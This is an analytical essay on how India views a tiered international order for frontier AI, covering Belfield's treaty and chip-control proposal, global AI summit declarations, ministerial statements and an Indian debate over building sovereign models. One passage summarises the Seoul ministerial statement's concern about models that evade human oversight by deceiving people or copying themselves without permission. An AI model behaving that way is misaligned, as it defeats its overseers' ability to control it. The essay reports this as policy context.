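# India's stance toward a tiered international AI order

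## What a tiered AI order is and what it would ask of India

A tiered AI order is an arrangement, by treaty, export rule or practice, that gives some states a greater right or ability than others to build or use the most capable AI, known as frontier AI. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI systems. Since 2023, some scholars, companies and governments have proposed international controls on these systems, mostly out of fear that a badly secured system could help someone make a weapon or could escape its developers' control.

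India matters to any such plan. It has nearly 1.5 billion people and a very large supply of engineers. In 2024 its government launched the IndiaAI Mission with Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees) to subsidise computing and fund Indian models. India also never signed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and under which all other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons.

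### Four forms of tier

The word "tier" covers arrangements that affect lower-tier states very differently. The mildest is a ranking of states by ability. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) classify countries by whether any developer headquartered there has trained a frontier model. They use the threshold in a Californian law, 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). Their "AI middle powers" are states that have no such developer but do have a significant market or regulator. France and Canada fall into this group because, by outside estimates, Mistral and Cohere used less computing than that to train their models. India has no developer above the threshold either. A ranking takes nothing away from a state, but governments can resent it (India's has publicly disputed one from the International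 Monetary Fund), and officials can later base a rule on it.

An export rule that rations chips by country takes away hardware that a country could otherwise buy. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to hold back China, and a short-lived American rule of 2025 put India in the middle of three groups of buyers. A state with plenty of chips may still depend on foreign companies for the models themselves. Under a rule on who may use a model, the supplier or its government decides which customers keep their access, as in the cut-off of American AI in June 2026. Such a rule cannot restrict open-weight models, because their trained parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run them.

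The remaining form is a treaty that fixes who may build AI. No such treaty exists. In principle, a treaty would give India more say than any other form, because it binds only the states that sign it, while Washington can write an export rule alone. The best-developed proposal shows that this protection could be weak.

### Belfield's treaty and its price

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, begins with national law. A government would set a threshold of training compute (the computing power used to train a model). The usual figure had become 10^26 FLOP. A company planning a training run above the threshold would have to tell the government beforehand. In time, it would also have to pass a risk assessment, protect the model from theft and let independent testers examine it before release.

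Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would add an International AI Agency on top of these national regimes. It would write common safeguards, check that states and companies follow them, and spread the benefits of frontier AI through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects. The agency would follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute pairs the promotion of nuclear energy with control over its military use. Checks would start with published documents and remote cryptographic monitoring, which can show whether chips are in use without revealing what they compute. Inspectors would enter data centres much later, if at all. Belfield points out that the IAEA itself took thirteen years to reach its model agreement on inspections.

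The pressure to comply would come from a second instrument, the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this idea from Article III of the NPT, under which parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the IAEA's safeguards. Chips suit this approach for two reasons. Stockpiling them is of little use because each generation goes out of date within years or even months, so the threat to withhold the next one remains effective. The agreement also needs very few members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold the key steps of the supply chain. Many of those steps have between one and three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and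 59 manufacturers.

Enforcement would tighten in stages. Producers and large buyers would first report every chip transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks six companies would be enough to begin with. Random audits would follow. Later chips might carry hardware that confirms their location by timing their reply to a signal, or a co-processor that needs a regularly renewed certificate from an outside party. Without the certificate, the chip would slow down or stop.

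Belfield's agreement differs from the NPT in one respect that India would notice. The NPT keeps its upper rank for states that tested a weapon before 1967, and no later conduct can earn a place there. Belfield's door stays open to any state that meets the safeguards. A government in India's place would still have to give up a good deal to walk through it:

- the freedom to train a very large model without notice, since the agency would have to approve its national regime first
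- sole control over its largest data centres, which outsiders would monitor and might one day inspect
- privacy about where its advanced chips are and, if the last hardware features arrived, certainty that they would keep running without a foreign party's consent.

In return, India would receive the right to buy advanced chips in bulk, some help from the agency, and some assurance that training runs elsewhere met the same standard. How good a deal this is depends on what India could buy without signing and on who judges compliance. Under Belfield's proposal, the agency would carry out inspections, but the participating states, which make the chips, would reassess a country that had returned to compliance.

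Belfield's plan would also have a partnership led by the United States, with its allies and their companies, carry out frontier training at jointly secured sites. India is not a US treaty ally, so it could have a clean record and a steady supply of chips and still be left out of that training. Even without any treaty, cost might produce much the same result. Belfield estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, and that its data centre would draw five gigawatts and need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

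Belfield concedes that critics could attack the agreement, like the NPT, as an unfair divide between states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who might resent it. Belfield replies that American export controls already shape the whole world market and have bipartisan support in Washington, so an agreement would at least offer a way to loosen them. That answer works for a country the controls have shut out, but it is weaker for India, which was not the target in 2022 and might face more conditions than before. Belfield also states openly that the whole design assumes progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute. Much better algorithms, or a practical way to train across scattered sites, would weaken the chip producers' control, and a state in the lower tier would have good reason to look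 for both.

### How near such an order is in December 2026

As of December 2026, tiers exist in practice and in export policy, but no treaty sets out who may build frontier AI, and no international agency inspects those who do.

The United States and China launched a bilateral dialogue on AI when Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026, but they left their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthrough.

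Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling what the word means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

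None of these understandings affects the right to build AI, but their format should trouble New Delhi. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Xavier, a senior fellow at the Centre for Social and Economic Progress in New Delhi, writes that a grand bargain between Washington and Beijing on technology, a "G2", would be India's worst nightmare. He connects this to an older grievance. India used to complain that it was shut out of the forums where others wrote the rules, and now finds that for much of technology no such forums exist. He sees no realistic prospect of a binding global treaty on AI.

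Companies have also proposed limits. On 23 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with a shared measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people grew more able, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal leaves out where the first limit should lie, who would check, and what would happen to a laboratory that broke it, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.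 In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

A limit of this kind applies to what a system can do, wherever its developer is based. That makes it closer to a universal ceiling, which binds every state equally, including the leaders, than to a tier. But the laboratories that would negotiate it are almost all American or Chinese, and in September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argued that the United States should lead on international standards. India could therefore face a ceiling that applied equally to every state but that it had no part in drafting. Altman and Brockman also write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems themselves, which is roughly the argument an Indian official would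 make for building one.

Most of the national regulation that Belfield's scheme relies on is missing too. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the two leaders as of July 2026 and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated, so an international agency would have few national regimes to certify. Schwab and colleagues also report an argument from Chatham House, the London policy institute, that serious coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. If so, the terms of a tiered order might be set quickly, leaving states outside the leading pair little time to bargain.

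### Strategic autonomy and who decides

Indian governments judge arrangements like these by whether they preserve strategic autonomy, a standing aim of foreign policy that succeeded Cold War non-alignment. It means keeping India's choices free from control by any one power or bloc. Basu (2026), in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, defines it as the ability to make trade-offs in domestic or foreign policy "without undue external influence", and adds that it is rarely absolute, because a country that wants to build up its own capabilities may need partners and come to depend on them. India therefore works with China and Russia in the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and with the United States and other democracies in technology coalitions. Xavier describes this as hedging. At the United Nations, India has voted for both American and Russian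 resolutions on cybersecurity because, Basu argues, a firm position on such questions could upset a partner and would gain India nothing specific. Strategic autonomy is compatible with dependence on foreign chips, so long as India has several suppliers and can change its mind. Dependence on a certificate that one group of states could decline to renew would be much harder to reconcile with that aim.

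Four bodies shape Indian policy on AI. The Prime Minister's Office sets the direction and settles disputes between ministries. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs the IndiaAI Mission and would have to write any threshold for training runs. The Ministry of External Affairs negotiates with other governments. NITI Aayog, the government policy think tank chaired by the prime minister, wrote the 2018 national AI strategy and has only an advisory role. These bodies may disagree, and Basu quotes analysts who find "multiple, differing views within the establishment" on domestic regulation. The governance plan India published in November 2025 sets out broad principles, but Basu considers it thin on detail. India would have to make it much more specific before an agency like Belfield's could certify anything.

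### Why India is a hard case

An order without India would exclude more than a sixth of humanity, a market that foreign technology companies badly want, and engineers on whom the global industry already relies. Yet India is behind the frontier. Xavier thinks that an Indian language model able to compete with American or Chinese ones would take massive public and private investment, in a country whose research budgets are meagre. This makes India hard to place in a tiered order. The leading states could let a state at the frontier help make the rules, and they could probably ignore a small one, but India expects to help make the rules without having the systems that would earn it that role. India also refused a lower rank under the NPT and accepted the consequences for decades, so a threat to stay out is at least credible.

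A country might stay out of a tiered order because it objects to the tier itself or because it objects to the terms. A holdout, the first kind, will not join on any terms that keep the tier. A bargainer, the second, will join in exchange for something such as chips, models or a vote in the agency. The two sound alike in public, because a bargainer can also denounce hierarchy to get better terms. A firm access guarantee, a promise not to withdraw chips or models once supplied, could bring in a bargainer but not a holdout. A universal ceiling might win over a holdout that objects to unequal treatment, but not one that wants to build without limits.

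Under a chip agreement, a state that makes no advanced chips could refuse to sign, but its data centres could then fall behind unless it found a supplier outside the group. India has tended to avoid such a choice. In Basu's account, it favours voluntary, non-binding platforms and avoids commitments that would tie it to a bloc. Xavier adds that it has long demanded a full part in writing any norm it is expected to follow. This approach has worked while nobody forced India to choose, but a rule that made further chip shipments conditional on signing would force it to.

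## What the Indian government has said and signed

Indian ministers rarely discuss a tiered AI order in the abstract. But when someone publicly put India in a lower tier in January 2026, a minister objected at once. India has also signed a text at each of four global AI summits since 2023. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches and India's votes at the United Nations provide some further evidence of its position.

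### Davos and the claim to the first group

On 20 January 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the Fund ranks countries' readiness for AI on physical infrastructure, workers' skills, the spread of AI through the economy, and regulation and ethics. The United States, Denmark and Singapore ranked highest. She also sorted countries more loosely into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is happening. She placed India towards the higher end of the index because of its bet on information technology.

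The moderator, Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group, then described India as "clearly in the second grouping" and asked how far it could act independently of Washington and Beijing. "Actually, clearly in the first group," replied Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. The transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026) shows that the description was Bremmer's, and NDTV's *India Was Called A 'Tier-2' AI Power* (2026) reported the same, but Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) presented Vaishnaw's reply as a rebuttal of Georgieva. Georgieva told the panel that she had put neither India nor Saudi Arabia in the second category and would accept their claims. Vaishnaw did question the Fund's criteria, but he was mostly objecting to Bremmer's simplified description.

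Vaishnaw argued that AI has five layers (applications, models, chips, infrastructure and energy) and that India is making very good progress in all of them. He expected India to become the world's biggest supplier of AI services, because Indian firms would study how a business works and build applications for it. He also cited Stanford rankings that put India near the top. His argument rests on India's activity across all five layers, which does not show that it leads in any of them, and Bremmer had put only the United States and China in the group that makes AI.

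More importantly for a tiered order, Vaishnaw also denied that being at the top confers much power. He said that models with 20 or 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can do 95 percent of the work. If a country switched off its very large model, he said, India would carry on with its own "bouquet" of smaller ones. According to him, a model with 50 billion parameters runs on a single graphics processor, and one with 30 billion, which can do 80 percent of the work, needs none. He added that the companies building the largest models might go bankrupt.

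He gave no source for the 95 percent figure, and he has used it in more than one way. On stage he used it for what small models could do, but in an interview reported in News On AIR's *Future of AI will be shaped by smaller, efficient models* (2026), he used it for the share of AI work they already handle worldwide. In the interview he also mentioned 12 Indian models with between 50 and 120 billion parameters, nearly all of them larger than the models he had praised on the panel. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't account for how much each task matters. The remaining 5 percent could include the uses that would lead governments to ration frontier AI, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a weapon.

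If Vaishnaw is right, though, India would lose little by accepting a limit on very large models. He did not draw that conclusion, and his ministry publicised the rank in the title of its account of the panel, *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026).

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

India signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories were the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) write in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, that the declaration established a consensus on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI and urged more collaboration on safety. MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi, explains in *India Prepares for February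 2026 AI Impact Summit* that the British feared misuse of AI and loss of control over it.

India's delegate, the junior technology minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar, spoke in more familiar terms. He said India viewed AI in terms of openness, safety, trust and accountability, according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). On the second day he asked for "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms", according to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal. This is close to the language of consumer protection, which is concerned with companies harming their users. He also pressed for wider international collaboration and invited every country to a meeting India would host that December as chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum.

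The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two political texts, and India signed only the second. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and agreed to launch a network of national AI safety institutes. India is not among the countries listed in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement. India was one of the 27, as the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) confirms. Singh and colleagues list India as a notable omission at Seoul, which is true only of the leaders' text.

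The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) covers frontier risk in far more detail than anything India signed at the next two summits. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the "design, development, deployment and use" of frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. They also accepted a role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries.

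India has therefore agreed on paper that developing a model, and not only using one, can be dangerous enough to need a threshold, but it has not agreed that anyone must stop at that threshold. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said at the time that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would work out where risks become severe. India gave up little by signing, since it had no frontier developer to restrain. A future negotiator could still cite the signature, because a universal ceiling would need thresholds of this kind.

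Modi co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In his opening address, published in full on his official website, PMINDIA, he called for collective global efforts to establish governance and standards that "address risks, and build trust". He said governance also meant promoting innovation and ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. He wanted countries to pool resources and develop open-source systems. He mentioned superior machine intelligence only as a worry of "some people", and answered that humans alone hold the key to their future.

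India helped preside over the Paris summit and signed its closing statement. By one count in Singh and colleagues, the signatories were 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, had attacked excessive regulation in his speech, while the British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security. MP-IDSA also judges the statement's recognition of AI safety to be weak.

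### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, which was its best chance yet to set the agenda. It chose seven themes, which it called chakras. The official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a heading for each theme, with at least one project or document under each.

| Heading | What the endorsers acknowledge | Attached project or document |
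|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | All countries need affordable access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption could speed development | Global AI Impact Commons, for sharing successful uses |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security matters, as do voluntary measures led by industry | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks |
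| Science | Researchers in more countries need infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for Social Empowerment | AI can widen access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human Capital | Workers and officials need new skills | Principles for reskilling and a playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI needs to use less energy and cost less | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

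The endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" these projects. They do not commit to joining or funding any of them, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text.

The Declaration mentions sovereignty once, in the preamble, where the endorsers promise to foster a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". The phrase means that the Declaration does not override any government's authority. It does not give states a right to build frontier AI or stop suppliers from cutting off customers.

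The language on access goes further. Under the first heading, the endorsers recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, since these are critical to enabling all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy" AI. "Develop" matters because a tiered order could let every country adopt and deploy AI while reserving frontier development for a few. The United States and China both endorsed the sentence. An Indian diplomat could quote it against a treaty that fixed who may build AI, but could not enforce it, because no supplier promises to sell anything, the text does not define "AI resources", and a country that trains only small models is also developing AI. According to Singh and colleagues, only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter, which deals specifically with access, fewer than a third of the number that endorsed the Declaration.

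The Declaration contains almost nothing on frontier risk. It does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier", and its endorsers say only that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important. Less than two years earlier, India had signed a statement on biological weapons, deception and self-copying models, but the text it put forward as host mentions none of these. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration and six in Paris. They note that the summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of testing material for developing countries, and take this as a sign that India remains committed to AI safety. That reading is generous, given that the Declaration has a Trusted AI Commons instead.

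The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, already has the final text's voluntary wording and gap on frontier risk, and the two versions hardly differ. American pressure at the summit therefore does not explain these features, though American negotiators and others may have shaped earlier drafts. India itself had wanted to move the summits away from frontier safety and towards practical use.

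The mild wording attracted signatures. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February, the day after the summit closed. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the number to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's current list, to which Colombia is the latest addition, has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts count the two organisations twice and report 92 countries plus two organisations. Russia signed, as did Britain and the United States, which had not signed the statement at the Paris summit. Pakistan, Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list.

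This was a diplomatic success for India, and Singh and colleagues see it as proof that a country of the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. But the signatures are poor evidence of agreement about who may build frontier AI. The Declaration avoids that question, so governments that disagree sharply on it could all sign. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) complains that the endorsers called for equitable AI while sidestepping the concentration of computing power, data and know-how in a few economies and companies.

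### Company promises and the American refusal

The summit also produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their models better in languages and cultures that the industry has neglected. Both promises are voluntary. They would help India because it has many languages and a large IT workforce.

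Neither concerns dangerous capabilities. At Seoul, by contrast, sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which leading developers were to publish frameworks for measuring their models' risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for binding rules, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, was less pleased. He said that in the corridors delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

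The bluntest statement on global rules came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and leader of the American delegation. The delegation also included senior officials from the State and Commerce departments and the ambassador to India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said, presenting this as settled policy that the administration had stated many times (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He criticised the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance for keeping up an atmosphere of fear, and warned governments against joining international efforts that were symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination".

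Kratsios addressed an Indian grievance by reminding his hosts that the previous administration's export rule had put countries like India in "a supposed second tier", and that President Trump had repealed it. He also used India's own language, saying that complete technological self-containment is unrealistic for any country but that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable". In practice this meant that countries would buy American chips and models and run them on infrastructure they own, while their national companies developed their own products. He announced a programme to integrate those companies into American systems, and several sources of finance for developing countries.

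An Indian official could welcome much of this. Kratsios rejected a treaty that would rank countries and disowned an export rule that had ranked them. But countries would still be ranked by ability, and he offered India no say over the decisions of the American government or American companies. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement of the Declaration noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. Signing was also easy for a government that rejects global governance, because the Declaration imposes no rules. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

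### Modi's compact

Modi wants more global rules than his country's Declaration contains. In an interview with the Indian news agency ANI to mark the summit, published by PMINDIA as *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally* (2026), he called for "a global compact on AI". Its principles would include effective human oversight, safety by design, transparency, and strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He compared it to international norms for aviation and shipping.

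The aviation comparison suits India because aviation rules require an aircraft to be safe whoever builds it, and they don't restrict manufacturing to the countries that started first. A compact on that model would set a common standard, which India could sign without accepting a lower rank. The prohibitions on Modi's list, however, apply to uses of AI. He did not propose a cap on any system's computing power or ability, or say whether the compact would be binding or who would inspect. Safety by design could in theory become a condition that developers must meet before training a large model, but Modi gave no sign of wanting that.

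In the same interview, Modi said India should be among the top three AI superpowers, "not just in the consumption of AI but in creation". This is hard to reconcile with Vaishnaw's argument at Davos a few weeks earlier that creating a very large model brings no geopolitical power, unless "creation" means the Indian-language models, applications and start-ups that Modi went on to describe. He did not mention the largest models. Still, a government that has promised its voters a place in the top three would find it awkward to sign a document that formally placed India below the top two.

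Modi opened the leaders' part of the summit on 19 February with a speech that compared AI to nuclear power. The official English account, PMINDIA's *Artificial Intelligence marks a transformative chapter in human history* (2026), reports that he noted both nuclear power's destructive potential and its positive contributions. The original speech, mostly in Hindi, appears in narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026) and is slightly stronger. In it he calls nuclear power the most powerful example of an earlier occasion when humanity had to decide what to do with a technology. Given India's past, he could have then attacked the NPT or warned against a new club of privileged states, but instead he said only that AI leads to disruption without direction and becomes a solution with the right direction.

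Modi's formula for AI policy was MANAV, the Hindi word for human. The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI. He explained national sovereignty in one short phrase, which the English account renders as "Data belongs to its rightful owner". This does not cover chips or models. His wish for power to be more widely distributed comes under accessible and inclusive AI, where he said AI should be a multiplier and not a monopoly.

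Modi was more pointed about secrecy, saying that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in confidence, but India believes it will benefit the world only when people share it. He said open code would let millions of young people make AI "better and safer", and asked the audience to resolve to develop it as a global common good. This position conflicts with the way the leading American companies work, and with any order that depends on restricting the best models to a few holders. It would also make a universal ceiling harder to enforce, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Modi did not discuss that difficulty. His examples of global standards were authenticity labels, watermarks and protection for children.

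### Binding limits and military AI

The Indian body most relevant to this subject is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, launched in January 2025. In the ANI interview, Modi described it as a dedicated mechanism to promote the "ethical, safe, and responsible deployment of AI systems". He said India's emerging framework for assessing risk considers national security as well as harm to vulnerable groups, citing deepfakes of women, child safety and threats to the elderly. Such work could help an international agency that wanted tests in Indian languages. It is a different job from approving a training run, and Modi mentioned no power to stop one. The legal duties he cited, on watermarks and the removal of harmful synthetic media, also apply to content that already exists.

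India has accepted general United Nations texts on civilian AI. According to MP-IDSA, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by consensus in 2024, calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and then a companion resolution on helping countries build capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. In 2025 members set up a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that Kratsios later criticised. None of these resolutions limits what a state may develop.

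India is much warier on weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed resolution 78/241, its first on lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action), by 152 votes to four. India voted against it, alongside Russia, Belarus and Mali. The resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report, and it banned nothing. Indian diplomats objected to the forum and wanted to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block an outcome.

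India has also held back from REAIM, a series of conferences on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. It did not join the roughly sixty states that endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 conference in Seoul. Since India avoids even voluntary texts on military AI, it would probably scrutinise a civilian treaty whose inspectors might enter data centres that its armed forces also use. The parallel is imperfect, because India could see limits on autonomous weapons as restraining itself but limits on frontier training as restraining richer rivals.

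Across these speeches, texts and votes, Indian officials repeatedly ask for access to AI and for a place among the countries that shape it. They have not said whether India would accept a limit on development, even one that bound the United States and China equally. The Seoul statement of 2024 comes closest, but India let its language drop when it hosted a later summit. Staying silent is useful to India because no one has yet made a binding offer, and stating its terms now would mean making concessions before receiving one.

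## Three views in India: build frontier AI, rely on access, or seek one limit for all

People outside the Indian government argue about frontier AI more openly than officials do. The debate intensified after 12 June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some writers want India to build frontier AI itself. Others want it to buy access and concentrate on using the technology widely. A smaller group wants India to campaign for one limit that also binds the United States and China. The camps overlap, since almost everyone wants Indian-language models. Few of these writers discuss a treaty directly, so how they would respond to a tiered order must mostly be inferred from what they write about dependence.

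### Build it, because suppliers can withdraw it

Kapoor and Zutshi, of the Institute for Competitiveness in India, set out the case for building in *The Economic Times* ten days after the cut-off. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The United States has long used export controls to slow the spread of strategic technology, including encryption source code, advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. The June order extended the practice to AI models.
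2. An AI company has to obey its own government. However reliable it is as a business partner, it is not a "sovereign player" and cannot promise that access will last.
3. Being a big customer doesn't help. India was Anthropic's second-largest consumer base and had recently asked for Mythos to study its uses in protecting banks and telecoms networks, and it lost access along with everyone else.
4. India therefore needs laboratories of its own that push towards the frontier.

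They call for an "AI continuity doctrine", a settled plan to keep the country running, and free to act, as access to frontier AI narrows. This would take more than buying processors and funding a few start-ups. They write that India needs the conditions for "ten Sarvams", referring to the developer Sarvam AI. They don't expect the big IT services firms to help much, because those firms grew by selling cheaper labour and spend little on research. They take Singapore as their example, which set up biomedical institutes and hired foreign scientists, such as Jackie Ying from MIT, before it had much of an industry. However, that took decades, which is a long time in AI.

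When other countries denied India nuclear technology, it developed its own, but Kapoor and Zutshi point out that nuclear capability reaches a threshold while frontier AI keeps changing. Their own proposal is therefore more expensive than it first looks, because an Indian laboratory that caught up in 2030 would have to spend heavily again to stay level in 2031.

Others drew the same lesson from the June cut-off. Major General Dilawar Singh (2026), in *The Anthropic Suspension*, called it a defining event in the geopolitics of AI and described frontier systems as foundational infrastructure for economies and national defence. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, warned Indians not to confuse access with ownership, according to Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026). Kumar has an obvious interest in this view because his company sells the alternative.

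T.V. Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of the IT company Infosys, proposed the largest sum in the debate. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported it as a fund of Rs 500 billion (about $5 billion) a year. Pai, who is chairman of Aarin Capital according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*, said India was "way behind". He also wanted a guarantee fund of Rs 2 trillion to build cloud services, hardware and chips, according to Inshorts' *India way behind on AI, needs ₹50,000 cr/yr fund*. The annual fund alone would provide nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget every year. But it would cover "deep tech" as well as AI, so frontier models would get only part of it.

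The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. The first three steps show that India should not depend on a service that a foreign government can end. But a foreign government cannot switch off an open-weight model running on Indian hardware, and Stan found people in India calling for wider use of such models, including Chinese ones. The conclusion that India must build at the frontier therefore also requires that published models will stay too far behind the best ones, or that their developers will stop publishing them. Kapoor and Zutshi do not argue for either claim.

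In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, Srinivasan (2026) agrees that dependence on foreign AI is dangerous but does not conclude that India must build a frontier model. He calls the choice between building one and remaining a customer forever "too crude" for a country with limited funds. He argues that India should own enough of each layer that no single decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley can shut down an Indian hospital or court. By 2030 he wants at least two credible sovereign models (ones India can run without anyone's permission) and tested fallback systems for critical services. This goal is much cheaper than building a frontier model, because a fallback only has to be adequate.

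Building its own model would still leave India dependent on other foreign technology. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) pointed to the foreign computing, software frameworks and platforms that India's AI relies on. Kapoor and Zutshi could fairly reply that a chip already in an Indian data centre normally keeps working after an export ban, while access to a model over the internet can be cut off suddenly. But to stay at the frontier, a laboratory also needs the next generation of chips.

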